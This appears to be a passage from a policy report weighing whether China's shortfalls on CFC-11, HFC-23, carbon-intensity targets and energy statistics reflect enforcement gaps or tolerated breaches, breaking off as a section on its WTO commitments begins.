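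Exposure probably did more to end the illegal use of CFC-11. Enforcement was patchy before May 2018, but afterwards the ministry ran two national campaigns and reported to other governments on what it had done. Factories still had a reason to use CFC-11, because China was still cutting supplies of HCFC-141b. An industry insider told Caixin in 2019 that the crackdown had raised the price of CFC-11 only briefly. That could mean illegal suppliers had returned, but emissions were so low that year that a collapse in demand is more likely.

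### The controls China added, and the gas that is still escaping

The most promising new measure is the monitoring of carbon tetrachloride production. Thousands of firms make foam, but in 2019 only 16 companies in China produced carbon tetrachloride, all as a by-product of making other chemicals. A regulator with limited staff can monitor 16 companies much more easily than it can search every foam workshop in Shandong. The ministry ordered the companies to install meters that record how much carbon tetrachloride they produce. From June to September 2019 it also sent 320 people, in two-week shifts, to watch the plants every day.

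China also equipped provincial inspectors with portable detectors, built six testing laboratories and started on two more. Ten legal chemical producers, which had their own interest in stopping illegal competitors, set up a hotline with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). In September 2019 the ministry clarified that the offence of producing without a permit covered chemicals that China had already phased out. Officials had earlier denied any regulatory vacuum, but the need for this clarification suggests that the law had been unclear. In 2024 the government raised the penalties substantially.

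These are lasting measures, which suggests Beijing wanted the problem to stay solved. The weakest part is independent measurement. China planned to start building stations to monitor ozone-depleting gases in 2021 and to take readings from 2022. In 2024, Yang wrote that China still needed to develop a robust national network. Other governments therefore still rely heavily on instruments in South Korea and Japan. In 2024, those governments approved $400,000 to study where else in the world stations might go.

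Official totals can't fill that gap. In September 2026 a Chinese vice-minister said the country had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since joining the Protocol, more than half of the total for all developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). That is a large amount, even allowing for the source. But such totals cover only production the government knows about, and similar figures looked good throughout the CFC-11 surge.

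Carbon tetrachloride is still escaping from eastern China. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Zhejiang University, took about 12,000 air samples at two sites there and estimated that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes a year in 2021 and 2022, no less than in 2019. China had reported only 120 tonnes for the uses that the Protocol restricts, such as solvents and cleaning agents. Weighted by harm to ozone, these emissions are about as large as the unexplained CFC-11 emissions were at their peak.

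This looks like another breach, but it may not be one. The Protocol allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride as an ingredient in other chemicals, and it does not control what escapes as a by-product or an impurity. Chinese use of it as an ingredient grew by about 70 per cent between 2015 and 2019. Li and colleagues also tested 456 samples of factory exhaust and found the highest concentrations at makers of machinery, which nobody had suspected and which the ministry's watch on the 16 producers does not cover. The emissions could therefore be legal, illegal or a mixture. They do not show that anyone has gone back to making CFC-11. (China's emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the Protocol also controls, are a separate dispute.)

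### Enforcement gap or tolerated breach?

Beijing never defended the use of CFC-11 as lawful, so its use was not central policy. Deliberate evasion by a state body is also a poor explanation, because no investigator has produced evidence of it. China's reports to the Protocol left out thousands of tonnes of production, but the officials who compiled them may not have known about that production.

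The first argument for an enforcement gap is that a self-interested Chinese government would have stopped the illegal production if it could. If illegal producers sold 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year and each tonne saved the buyer $150, the whole foam industry saved between $6 million and $10.5 million a year. The $150 figure comes from one company and the saving probably varied, but even several times that total would have been trivial to the Chinese state. Allowing the production put at risk China's good reputation in a treaty where it had done well, and its income from the Multilateral Fund. Japan warned in July 2018 that it might find it hard to keep up its contributions to the fund if developing countries were still producing the gas.

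The work was also easy to hide. Illegal plants were small and cheap to build, many had no registration or even a name, and some moved regularly. Regulators were not looking for a chemical that the industry had supposedly abandoned years earlier. After other countries complained, officials arrested suspects, admitted that their monitoring was weak and fixed much of it. Emissions then fell. Chayes and Chayes would call this a lack of capacity.

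The argument that the breach was tolerated rests on what officials had already written. In 2016 an environment office in Shandong described "quite vigorous" illegal production of CFC-11. In 2017 Shao Changying, who handled compliance at the provincial environment office, wrote in a Chinese trade journal that the foam industry was still using a large volume of it. She blamed the rising price of HCFC-141b and the low risk of punishment, much the same explanation foreign investigators reached a year later. Anyone at the ministry who followed the foam industry could have read her article.

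Beijing had other warnings. Its own tally showed 14 illegal CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018. A Chinese court had dealt with the Shandong plant that made 1,100 tonnes, after its waste killed fish at nearby farms. The ministry was restricting the legal substitute and could have predicted the effect on prices. Yet before 2018 it gave inspectors no portable detectors and built no stations to measure the gas, although South Korea and Japan already had such stations. A manager at a legitimate chemical company told the New York Times that local governments "turn a blind eye" because there was money to be made. He was talking about his competitors, but the tip-offs in Hebei fit his account.

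The ministry's behavior in May 2019 also looks bad. Its centre said large-scale use was impossible, although Shandong's officials had been describing it for three years, and the authorities found another illegal plant in Henan that same month. This might have been a cover-up, but the ministry might equally have been defensive and repeating what the industry had told it. It kept closing plants and tightening controls while it argued.

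An enforcement gap better explains how the surge began. It is less convincing for 2016 and 2017, when the central government could easily have known how widespread the problem was and there is little sign of a national response. By January 2018, four months before the scientists published, it had begun to act, which suggests it was not content to let the cheating continue. It is much easier to believe that local officials tolerated the cheating, at least in some places, though Shandong's provincial officials closed plants and wrote candidly about the ones they had missed.

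The main gap in the evidence is whether the Shandong warnings reached senior officials in Beijing, and what they did in response. In 2019 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee suggested that China hire a consultant from outside the government to study what had led to the illegal production. A frank study with access to the ministry's files could show whether Beijing had missed the warnings or ignored them.

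## HFC-23 emissions above the reported figures

Air measurements also suggest that China under-reports its emissions of HFC-23 (trifluoromethane), another gas that the Montreal Protocol controls. HFC-23 does not damage the ozone layer, but over a century it warms the climate 14,700 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. About 95 per cent of it forms as waste when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for Teflon. China makes more than two-thirds of the world's HCFC-22.

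A factory can destroy the waste gas by burning it. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports cost estimates that the Chinese government gave the UN in 2017. Installing an incinerator costs $4 million to $7 million, and running it costs $5 to $9 for each kilogram destroyed. That running cost equals 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, whereas capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide itself costs at least $15. At $5 to $9 per kilogram, destroying all the HFC-23 that eastern China emitted in 2023 would have cost between $28 million and $50 million. That is a small sum for a country, but a company usually gets no return on its share unless somebody pays it to destroy the gas.

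### What "to the extent practicable" requires

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced many ozone-destroying gases. China ratified it in June 2021, and it took effect there on 15 September, according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*. Under the amendment, countries must destroy the HFC-23 that forms when their plants make HCFC-22 or other HFCs, but only "to the extent practicable".

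The treaty does not define those words. Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, said that a country meets the requirement if it reports destroying some HFC-23 at each facility. Avipsa Mahapatra of EIA's American branch thinks "practicable" means whatever is technically feasible, regardless of cost. Good incinerators destroy more than 99 per cent of the gas, but on Seki's reading a plant that burned a tenth of it might comply.

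The Multilateral Fund requires the projects it pays for to keep HFC-23 emissions at or below 0.1 per cent of the weight of the main product. The United States has the same limit in its domestic rules. The amendment itself does not bind China to either standard.

Countries that make HCFC-22 must also report how much HFC-23 escapes in the process. A country could satisfy a lenient reading of "practicable" and still break this rule by reporting a false figure.

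### Factory figures and air measurements

A plant calculates its reported HFC-23 emissions from the amount of HCFC-22 it makes. It produces HFC-23 equal to about 2.3 to 2.8 per cent of that weight, then subtracts what it has destroyed. Suppose a plant makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 750 tonnes of HFC-23 in a year. If its incinerator destroys 99.8 per cent of the HFC-23, 1.5 tonnes escape. If the incinerator is off for one month while production continues, more than 60 tonnes escape. A plant that calculates its emissions from the incinerator's rated performance, without recording when it was off, would report about a fortieth of the true amount.

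Scientists estimate HFC-23 emissions from the gas's concentration in the air. HFC-23 lasts for about 228 years, so nearly all of it stays in the air, and the yearly rise in its concentration shows how much the world has released. In *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), Adam, Western and colleagues measured that rise at five remote stations, from Ireland to Tasmania. To estimate emissions from eastern China, they used the station at Gosan in South Korea and traced the gas back along the wind, as other researchers had done with CFC-11.

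Global HFC-23 emissions fell from an estimated 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, give or take about 900 tonnes. Countries reported a total of only 2,800 tonnes in 2021, the latest year with a complete set of reports, so even the lower estimate for 2023 was five times as large. Eastern China emitted an estimated 5,600 tonnes in 2023, or 40 per cent of the world total. In 2021 it emitted roughly 4,600 tonnes, while China reported 1,100 for the whole country.

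The measurements and the factory reports could both be right if much of the HFC-23 comes from sources that the reports leave out. Adam and colleagues checked the main candidates, including Teflon production, the manufacture of other HFCs and newer refrigerants that break down into HFC-23 in the air. Even at the highest published emission rates, these sources and the officially reported emissions added up to only 4,600 of the 15,500 tonnes that the world emitted in 2021. But the published rates could be far too low. Hu Jianxin, the Peking University professor who disputed the CFC-11 estimates, has measured small amounts of HFC-23 at other kinds of chemical plant in China and thinks they may add up to a lot.

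Something similar may have happened with other industrial gases. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, studied CFC-113 and CFC-114. Reported production fell between 2004 and 2019, but emissions did not. They suspect growing unreported production in developing countries. Some of this production could be legal, because the Protocol does not require a factory to report a gas that it makes and uses up within one continuous process, or one that forms as an unwanted by-product. These exemptions do not cover HFC-23 from HCFC-22 plants.

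China is responsible for only part of the gap between reported and actual HFC-23 emissions. The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel attributed about 20 to 50 per cent of the gap to unreported Chinese emissions, IISD wrote after the treaty's 2024 meeting. About 8,300 tonnes of the 2023 emissions came from outside eastern Asia, and most of that cannot be traced to a country with the existing monitoring stations. India reported no emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022. For 2021, Russia reported about 1,100 tonnes to the UN's climate body and none to its ozone body. No station is well placed to check emissions from India, Russia, or China outside its eastern regions.

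### Who paid for the burning

Chinese plants have had three successive reasons to destroy HFC-23. From 2006, they could earn credits under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism for destroying the gas and sell those credits to richer countries, which counted them towards their own climate targets. Chinese companies received billions of dollars from these credits and from later Chinese subsidies. When the credits ended in 2014, China started its own programme, and its planning agency promised to eliminate HFC-23 emissions from HCFC-22 plants by 2019. The legal duty under Kigali followed in 2021.

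The emissions up to 2019 in this table come from *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023), and the later ones come from Adam and colleagues.

| Period | Reason to destroy the gas | What China or its plants reported | Measured emissions from eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | Carbon credits | Large amounts destroyed at plants that earned credits | 5,000 tonnes in 2008, with a dip from 2010 to 2012 |
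| 2013–2014 | Credits running out | Destruction for credits fell almost to zero | Rising |
| 2015–2019 | Chinese programme, with subsidies | 45 per cent destroyed in 2015, 99.8 per cent in 2018 | 5,700 tonnes in 2015, 9,500 in 2019 |
| From September 2021 | Legal duty | 1,100 tonnes emitted in 2021 | About 4,600 tonnes in 2021, 5,600 in 2023 |

Plants may have stopped burning the gas when the credits ended because nobody was paying them to, but that explanation does not fit the next period. Between 2014 and 2016, companies installed 13 destruction systems on production lines that had never earned credits, and by 2018 China was reporting almost total destruction. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) found that worldwide emissions rose between 2014 and 2017, when they should have fallen by 87 per cent. Plants may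 have installed incinerators and then not run them properly. Credits had rewarded each tonne destroyed, which gave owners a strong reason to keep the equipment working.

Park and colleagues' figures imply that eastern China's plants generated about 13,000 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2018. Adam and colleagues later estimated that the region emitted 8,000 tonnes that year. If all of it came from those plants, they destroyed around 40 per cent of the HFC-23 they generated, which is substantial but far below 99.8 per cent.

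Most of the later fall in emissions seems to have come before the legal duty took effect. The figure for 2023 is higher than the one for 2021, though the difference is within the margins of error. Adam and colleagues also smooth their estimates across neighbouring years, so the estimates can't show exactly when emissions changed. Still, they don't show the sharp drop one would expect if about 20 plants had started obeying a new law in September 2021.

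Park and colleagues think secret HCFC-22 factories are a poor explanation for the extra HFC-23. China has found a few cases of illegal production, and such plants would be unlikely to burn their waste. But the emissions came from areas with known plants, and the amount of HCFC-22 in the air roughly matched the amount expected from China's official production figures. Park and colleagues also calculated that secret factories would have needed to make about 977,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 between 2015 and 2019. They compare this five-year total with eastern China's output in 2018 alone, which makes it look larger than it is. Per year, it is roughly a third of the region's known production, though an illegal industry of that size would still be very hard to hide.

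### What Beijing and the other parties did

China offered a detailed rebuttal over CFC-11 but has not done so over HFC-23. In 2023 Yuan Liu, who directs Montreal Protocol work at a centre under the environment ministry, called HFC-23 "an important and complex issue" that scientists were investigating. China's embassy in Washington said the country had made "solid efforts of compliance". When the treaty's members discussed the gap in 2024, the Chinese delegate argued that they needed more research and greater technical capacity.

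Seki said in 2025 that no cases of non-compliance were under investigation. This is weak evidence that China complied, because she also said the Secretariat takes countries' destruction figures "at the face value".

The members have met three times since the dispute became prominent but have not required anyone to cut emissions or correct a report. In 2024 they agreed to share atmospheric data voluntarily. In Nairobi in November 2025, their experts estimated the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes and said that new information had not changed their basic conclusions. One delegation wanted more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the negotiators removed the reference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In the final text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*, the members ask the experts for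 another update and invite countries to explain how they calculate their emissions.

The same meeting found Armenia, Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe in non-compliance for not filing their 2024 data on time. Missing the deadline automatically puts a country in breach, but a discrepancy between its reported figures and atmospheric measurements does not.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members returned to Kigali in November 2026, where they again encouraged voluntary data sharing and asked for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries.

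China's domestic rules have moved slowly too. In September 2021 the environment ministry told plants to stop venting HFC-23 and destroy as much of it as possible, but set no numerical limit or penalty. In January 2024 it published draft rules on measuring and reporting emissions, which set a very strict standard of 99.99 per cent destruction. The rules had not taken effect by May 2025. Hu, who contributed to the draft, said that the ministry cared about the issue and that many people were auditing plants. He was not sure what had caused the delay, but said "the companies still complain".

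### Why lack of capacity is a weaker excuse here

Weak capacity largely explains how the CFC-11 surge began. But HCFC-22 is made in large legal plants rather than hidden workshops, and the ministry published a list of all 21 plants in November 2023. In 2019 it had already shown that it could supervise an industry of this size by closely monitoring the 16 carbon tetrachloride producers.

Beijing also had plenty of warning. Stanley and colleagues published their global findings in January 2020, and Park and colleagues traced much of the excess to eastern China in 2023. Since then the ministry has known about the discrepancy and where to look, but it has left its own draft rules pending. If "practicable" means anything close to the Multilateral Fund's standard, this looks more like a breach the government tolerated than a gap in enforcement. EIA goes further and calls the continuing emissions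 contrary to the amendment. On Seki's reading, China may have met its duty to destroy the gas, and its reporting would be the more serious problem.

There is no good evidence of deliberate evasion. Central officials may simply have added up the plants' reported figures, and the fall in emissions since 2019 suggests that someone made improvements. But each new set of measurements makes it harder to believe that the ministry trusts those figures. Records of when each incinerator was running and how much gas it received would help greatly to settle the question. So far, other governments have only invited countries to provide such information.

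### The separate cap on HFC use

The Kigali Amendment also limits the HFCs that companies make on purpose, mainly for refrigeration and air conditioning. China had to freeze its production and consumption at a baseline level in 2024 and must cut them by 10 per cent by 2029. The final step for China's group of developing countries is an 80 per cent cut by 2045, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

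China's HFC emissions can rise without breaching this cap, because it applies to what a country produces and consumes, and the gas inside an air conditioner may leak out years after the sale. The cap also left China room to increase its use after the freeze began. In 2023 China used HFCs equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 85 per cent of its baseline, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's*. Even the 2029 limit is 45 million tonnes above that level, and the next cut is not due until 2035.

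In September 2026 Xu Bijiu, a vice-minister of ecology and environment, said China had cut HFC use by 759 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with the baseline. The whole baseline is about 905 million tonnes a year by EIA's figures, so Xu was presumably adding up several years. Xinhua reported the cut as part of China "overfulfilling" its targets under the amendment, and did not mention HFC-23. China may well have kept within the cap, but doing so has required little so far. The measured results for HFC-23 are much worse, and plants would have had to spend money every year to destroy the gas.

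## Carbon targets and the reliability of Chinese energy statistics

China's promises on carbon dioxide (CO2) cover far more pollution than its promises on HFCs, but they leave it much freer to decide what counts as success. The country produces around 29 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Energy Institute. Its main targets have limited carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 it emits per unit of GDP, rather than its total emissions.

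### What China pledged and what happened

Around the time of the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, China pledged to cut its carbon intensity by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. In 2014 it promised a cut of 60 to 65 per cent by 2030, and in 2021 it raised that to more than 65 per cent. It has also pledged to peak its CO2 emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. In September 2025 Xi announced goals for 2035, including China's first target for cutting total greenhouse gas emissions.

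| Pledge | Result so far |
| --- | --- |
| Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | Met, with a cut of about 48% |
| Carbon intensity 18% below 2020 by 2025 (domestic plan) | Missed: 17.7% on a new official measure, 12.4% on the old one |
| Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | About 55% by 2025 on the old measure |
| CO2 emissions to peak before 2030 | Flat or falling since March 2024 |
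| 25% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | 21.7% in 2025 |
| 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar power by 2030 | Met in 2024, with about 1,410 GW |
| Greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | Too early to judge |
| 3,600 GW of wind and solar power by 2035 | 1,840 GW in 2025 |

Figures published by the London School of Economics imply that China had cut its carbon intensity by about 48 per cent by 2020. China cut it by a further 12.4 per cent from 2020 to 2025, and would then have needed another 23 per cent cut to reach 65 per cent by 2030.

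China did best on building clean power. UNEP's *China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contribution Report* records that China passed its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity about six years early. By the end of 2025 it had 1,840 GW, according to People's Daily's *China steps up efforts to combat climate change* (2026), which reports official figures. That was about 430 GW more than a year earlier. To reach its 2035 goal, China needs to add only about 176 GW a year, well under half that pace. Meeting such a shallow commitment would be weak evidence of how China treats commitments that require sacrifice.

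The 2035 emissions target is also vague. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the pledge points out that China has not defined the peak from which it will measure the cut. A higher peak would make the target easier to meet.

China's carbon dioxide emissions may already have peaked. In *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, Lauri Myllyvirta (2026), lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, estimates that they fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, the largest quarterly fall since the Covid lockdowns of 2022. Solar, wind and nuclear generation grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand, a change that should last. But the Hormuz crisis also cut oil use, and emissions over the first nine months were down by only 0.5 per cent.

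### How carbon intensity can fall while emissions rise

Suppose a country's economy grows from 100 units to 130 over five years, while its CO2 emissions grow from 100 units to 107. Its carbon intensity, which is emissions divided by economic output, falls from 1 to about 0.823, or by 17.7 per cent. The country has almost met an 18 per cent target, although its emissions have risen by 7 per cent.

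These are roughly China's official results for 2020 to 2025. If emissions had instead risen to 114, as China's earlier statistics implied, intensity would have fallen by about 12 per cent. An intensity target limits emissions only relative to economic output, so a fast-growing country can meet it without cutting its total emissions. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for another 17 per cent cut in intensity and sets no absolute cap. Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* to the plan argues that China should move to absolute targets, in line with good international practice.

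### What the Paris Agreement requires

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a binding treaty, but it does not oblige a country to reach its climate target. Each member chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years. It must also take domestic measures aimed at meeting the target and report on its emissions and progress. The International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion in July 2025 that states must exercise due diligence in pursuing their targets, which means they must make a serious effort, but failure is not in itself a breach. The treaty's compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

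China could therefore miss its 2030 intensity target without breaking international law, provided it had really tried to meet it. The 18 per cent goal for 2021 to 2025 carries even less weight internationally, because it comes from a domestic five-year plan that Beijing uses to direct ministries and provinces.

The duty to report is firmer. China must publish an account of its emissions and progress, normally every two years. It filed its first transparency report in 2024, and the next is due by the end of 2026. The reports lag well behind events, as the latest full inventory China has published is for 2021. China may define its targets as it chooses, so it could change a definition without breaching the treaty, but it would have more trouble justifying a report that left out emissions.

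### The disputed result for 2021 to 2025

Every February, China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes the previous year's change in carbon intensity. *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that, on this measure, intensity fell by 12.4 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, acknowledged that the pandemic and trade tensions had made the targets "more challenging" to meet. Yet in March 2026 the next five-year plan put the fall over the same five years at 17.7 per cent, just short of the 18 per cent goal.

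The bureau had changed what it counted. The old measure covered all fossil fuels, including coal and oil that chemical plants use as raw material. The new one leaves out this raw material and adds emissions from industrial processes such as making cement. Both changes improved the result, because cement production fell by 30 per cent over the five years as construction slumped, while the use of fossil fuels as raw material grew by about 13 per cent a year. The bureau mentioned the new scope only in a footnote to its annual report. In 2024 the government had changed its measure of energy intensity in a similar way.

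Myllyvirta tried to reproduce the new figure. The old statistics implied that annual emissions had grown by 1,430 million tonnes since 2020, and the new ones implied growth of 690 million. Lower cement output could explain about 300 million tonnes of the difference, and carbon stored in products such as plastics another 100 million, but some other sources, such as waste incineration, had grown. These adjustments reduced the increase to about 1,070 million tonnes, which left 380 million unexplained, or about 3 per cent of China's emissions.

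The bureau may have excluded some emissions without saying so, or it may have poor data on the chemical industry. China's inventories give some support to the second explanation. They show emissions from chemical processes growing by 13 per cent between 2018 and 2021, while the industry's use of fossil fuels as raw material grew by 29 per cent.

Three specialists from the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, defended the change in the Dialogue Earth article *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that the new measure is more complete because local governments and companies are now accountable for process emissions that the main target used to exclude. Adding cement while its output is falling also means that any rebound will count against the target. They warn that outsiders can't calculate emissions precisely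 from intensity figures, because China often revises its GDP data and does not publish process emissions every year.

These are good reasons to use the new measure in future, but they don't justify applying it to a target that China set on the old one. The specialists concede that the timing makes the result look better. They estimate that intensity fell by 13 to 15 per cent on the old measure, so they and Myllyvirta agree that China missed the original target by a wide margin. They also agree that China should publish more data.

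Myllyvirta and the Beijing specialists disagree about the effect on the 2030 pledge. According to LSE, China would have needed a 23 per cent cut between 2025 and 2030 on the old measure, but the plan requires only 17 per cent on the new one. Myllyvirta calculates that China can now meet the pledge even if emissions rise over those five years, whereas the old measure would have required them to fall. The Beijing specialists reply that the pledge to the UN has not changed, and that the national inventory will determine whether China has met it. This would be reassuring if China recalculated its 2005 emissions by the same method it uses for 2030. The transparency report due this year could show whether it does by explaining the method.

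Teng Fei of Tsinghua University says in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* that the new 17 per cent target could still be harder to achieve than the previous 18 per cent. The property slump reduced demand for steel and cement in the last plan period, and nobody knows whether the decline will continue.

### The missing coal

Chinese energy statistics had a poor reputation long before this dispute. The bureau publishes energy figures for the whole country and for each province. The provincial figures should add up to the national ones, but *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) found that they did not. For 2010, the national data implied CO2 emissions of 7.7 billion tonnes, while the provincial data implied 9.1 billion. The 1.4-billion-tonne difference was larger than Japan's annual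 emissions.

Coal accounted for 71 per cent of the gap. The bureau attributed the gap to provinces using different factors to convert fuels into standard units of energy. Guan and colleagues checked this by comparing the physical quantities, which need no conversion. The provinces reported burning 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, but the national total was only 3,163 million, a difference that conversion factors could not explain.

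Guan and colleagues thought the provincial and national totals were both probably wrong. Beijing judged local officials by economic growth, so officials exaggerated their output and then reported enough energy use to match. The provinces' GDP figures added up to about 9 per cent more than the national figure. The national figures missed coal from small mines, many of which kept no records. Beijing had ordered many small mines to close in the late 1990s, but some reopened or moved once the pressure eased, much as CFC-11 makers did later. Guan and colleagues also thought national energy-saving targets had unintentionally encouraged under-reporting of coal.

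China corrected much of the national undercount itself. In 2015 the bureau raised its coal figures for earlier years by up to 17 per cent, according to the news report *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015). The increase for 2012 alone was 600 million tonnes, more than 70 per cent of what the United States burned in a year. The US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) put the largest revision at 14 per cent when measured by energy content. The change added almost a billion tonnes, about 3 per cent of the world total, to estimates of China's annual CO2 emissions, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s coal consumption and CO2 emissions*.

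The revision that foreign newspapers treated as a revelation in November 2015 came from China's own statistics bureau, not from a leak or a foreign investigation. The bureau incorporated the results of a national economic census into the new figures and gave detailed data to the International Energy Agency, which describes them in *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* notes that China had published a yearbook with the revisions on 1 August 2015, four months before the Paris climate conference. A government trying to hide its emissions would have had good reason to wait until the conference was over.

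### How much carbon is in Chinese coal?

To estimate emissions from coal, researchers multiply the tonnes burned by an emission factor, the amount of carbon that each tonne releases. Many international databases used default factors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* (2015), Liu, Guan and colleagues tested these defaults against 602 coal samples from China's 100 largest mining areas and data from 4,243 mines.

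Chinese coal contains a lot of ash and relatively little carbon. The samples and mine data gave a factor of about 0.50 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal, while Liu and colleagues took the IPCC default to be 0.71. On a billion tonnes of coal, the difference is almost 800 million tonnes of CO2. Liu and colleagues describe their factor as 40 per cent lower than the default, but these figures put it about 30 per cent lower.

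Liu and colleagues also found that China had used about 10 per cent more energy between 2000 and 2012 than its national statistics showed, but the lower emission factor more than offset this. Their estimate of China's emissions in 2013 was 14 per cent below that of a leading international database. Their estimate for 2005 was 12 per cent below the figure China had reported to the UN, so on this evidence China had overstated its emissions.

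Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?*, rejected much of this. They pointed out that the IPCC has no single default for coal, and that its values work out at about 0.32 for lignite, a low-grade brown coal, and 0.71 for the coking coal that steelmakers use. Liu and colleagues had compared the average for all Chinese coal with the value for the richest type. China's own inventory used local data that gave about 0.53, fairly close to the new measurements. It also included sources that Liu and colleagues left out, such as lime production and waste incineration. On a like-for-like basis, Teng and Zhu put the gap at 6 to 8 per cent.

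Zhu worked at an institute under China's planning agency, which had produced the inventory, so Teng and Zhu were not neutral. But anyone can check the point about coking coal against the IPCC's tables. The excessive emission factor was therefore mainly a problem in foreign estimates, and China's official factor was at most slightly too high. Despite their links to the government, Teng and Zhu were also defending a higher estimate of China's emissions against a lower one.

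### What outsiders can check today

Outside analysts can follow China's emissions closely, but they depend heavily on Chinese data. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 March 2026* (2026) reports that official statistics released in early 2026 showed a 0.3 per cent fall in emissions from energy and industry in 2025, the same figure an earlier outside analysis had reached. This match gives only limited support to the official figure, because such analyses combine commercial data with official statistics. They can expose a faulty calculation or a changed definition, but might repeat an error in the underlying coal data.

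Customs records are more independent, because other countries also record their coal sales to China. Satellites offer another check, because they can detect nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns. Liu and colleagues estimated that energy use grew faster from 2000 to 2010 than official figures showed, and found that satellite readings fitted their estimate better. Measuring CO2 itself is harder than measuring CFC-11, because forests, soils and oceans absorb and release huge amounts of it. An air-monitoring station that could help to expose thousands of tonnes of an illegal industrial gas would struggle to show that a country's reported CO2 total was 3 per cent too low.

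China's carbon market, in which companies need permits for their emissions, depends on what those companies report. It covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of CO2, or more than 65 per cent of the national total, according to Global Times' *China's cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026). Power companies that understate their emissions need fewer permits, so they have a reason to cheat. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly named four firms that had helped power companies to falsify data. The maximum fine for a false report was then 30,000 yuan, less than $5,000. Rules in force since May 2024 allow fines of up to 2 million yuan, or up to ten times the illegal gains in larger cases. These penalties give China better tools against cheating by companies, but they don't check the national statistics that Beijing compiles.

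### What the errors suggest about intent

| Dispute | Likely direction of the error |
| --- | --- |
| Provincial energy data for 2010 | Too high, because local officials exaggerated output |
| National coal figures before 2015 | Too low, by up to 17% |
| Foreign estimates that used the IPCC factor for coking coal | Too high |
| China's report to the UN for 2005 | Possibly too high, by 6 to 12% |
| Growth in emissions from 2020 to 2025 on the new measure | Probably too low |

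The errors up to 2015 seem to come mostly from weak statistics and from local officials who wanted promotion. A government that systematically hid its emissions would be unlikely to let its provinces report emissions that add up to more than the national total, publish a large upward revision just before a climate conference, or give the UN a figure above independent estimates. The errors are therefore an enforcement gap, to the extent that China had promised accurate figures at all.

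But errors in both directions do not prove good faith, because some errors matter more than others. China's main targets depend on the change in emissions over time. If the bureau raises its coal figures for every year by 10 per cent, the percentage fall in carbon intensity stays the same. China could therefore admit to burning far more coal without putting its targets at much risk, which makes the 2015 revision a smaller concession than it appears.

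The 2026 change affected the trend itself. It came when China was about to miss a target by a wide margin, it brought the official result within 0.3 percentage points of that target, and the bureau has not published the method. Local officials cannot have been responsible, since the central government chose the definition. The central government also published the fuel data that let Myllyvirta spot the problem within months, so it did not hide the discrepancy. The best explanation is that Beijing used its freedom to define the target to make its record look better. If the missing 380 million tonnes turn out to be emissions that officials knew about and left out of China's reports to the UN, the case for deliberate evasion would be much stronger.

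## World Trade Organization promises and trade deals with Washington

China sets its own climate targets, but it had to negotiate its trade obligations with other governments, and it joined the WTO in December 2001 after about 15 years of talks. WTO members accept common trade rules and can bring a case against any member that breaks them. The cases brought against China since then are the best evidence of how Beijing behaves when an international panel rules against it.

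### The terms of 2001

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on stricter terms than almost any other member except Russia, according to *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In *World Trade Organization*, the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, counted nearly 700 individual commitments by China. The legal text, the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), includes several duties that most members do not have.

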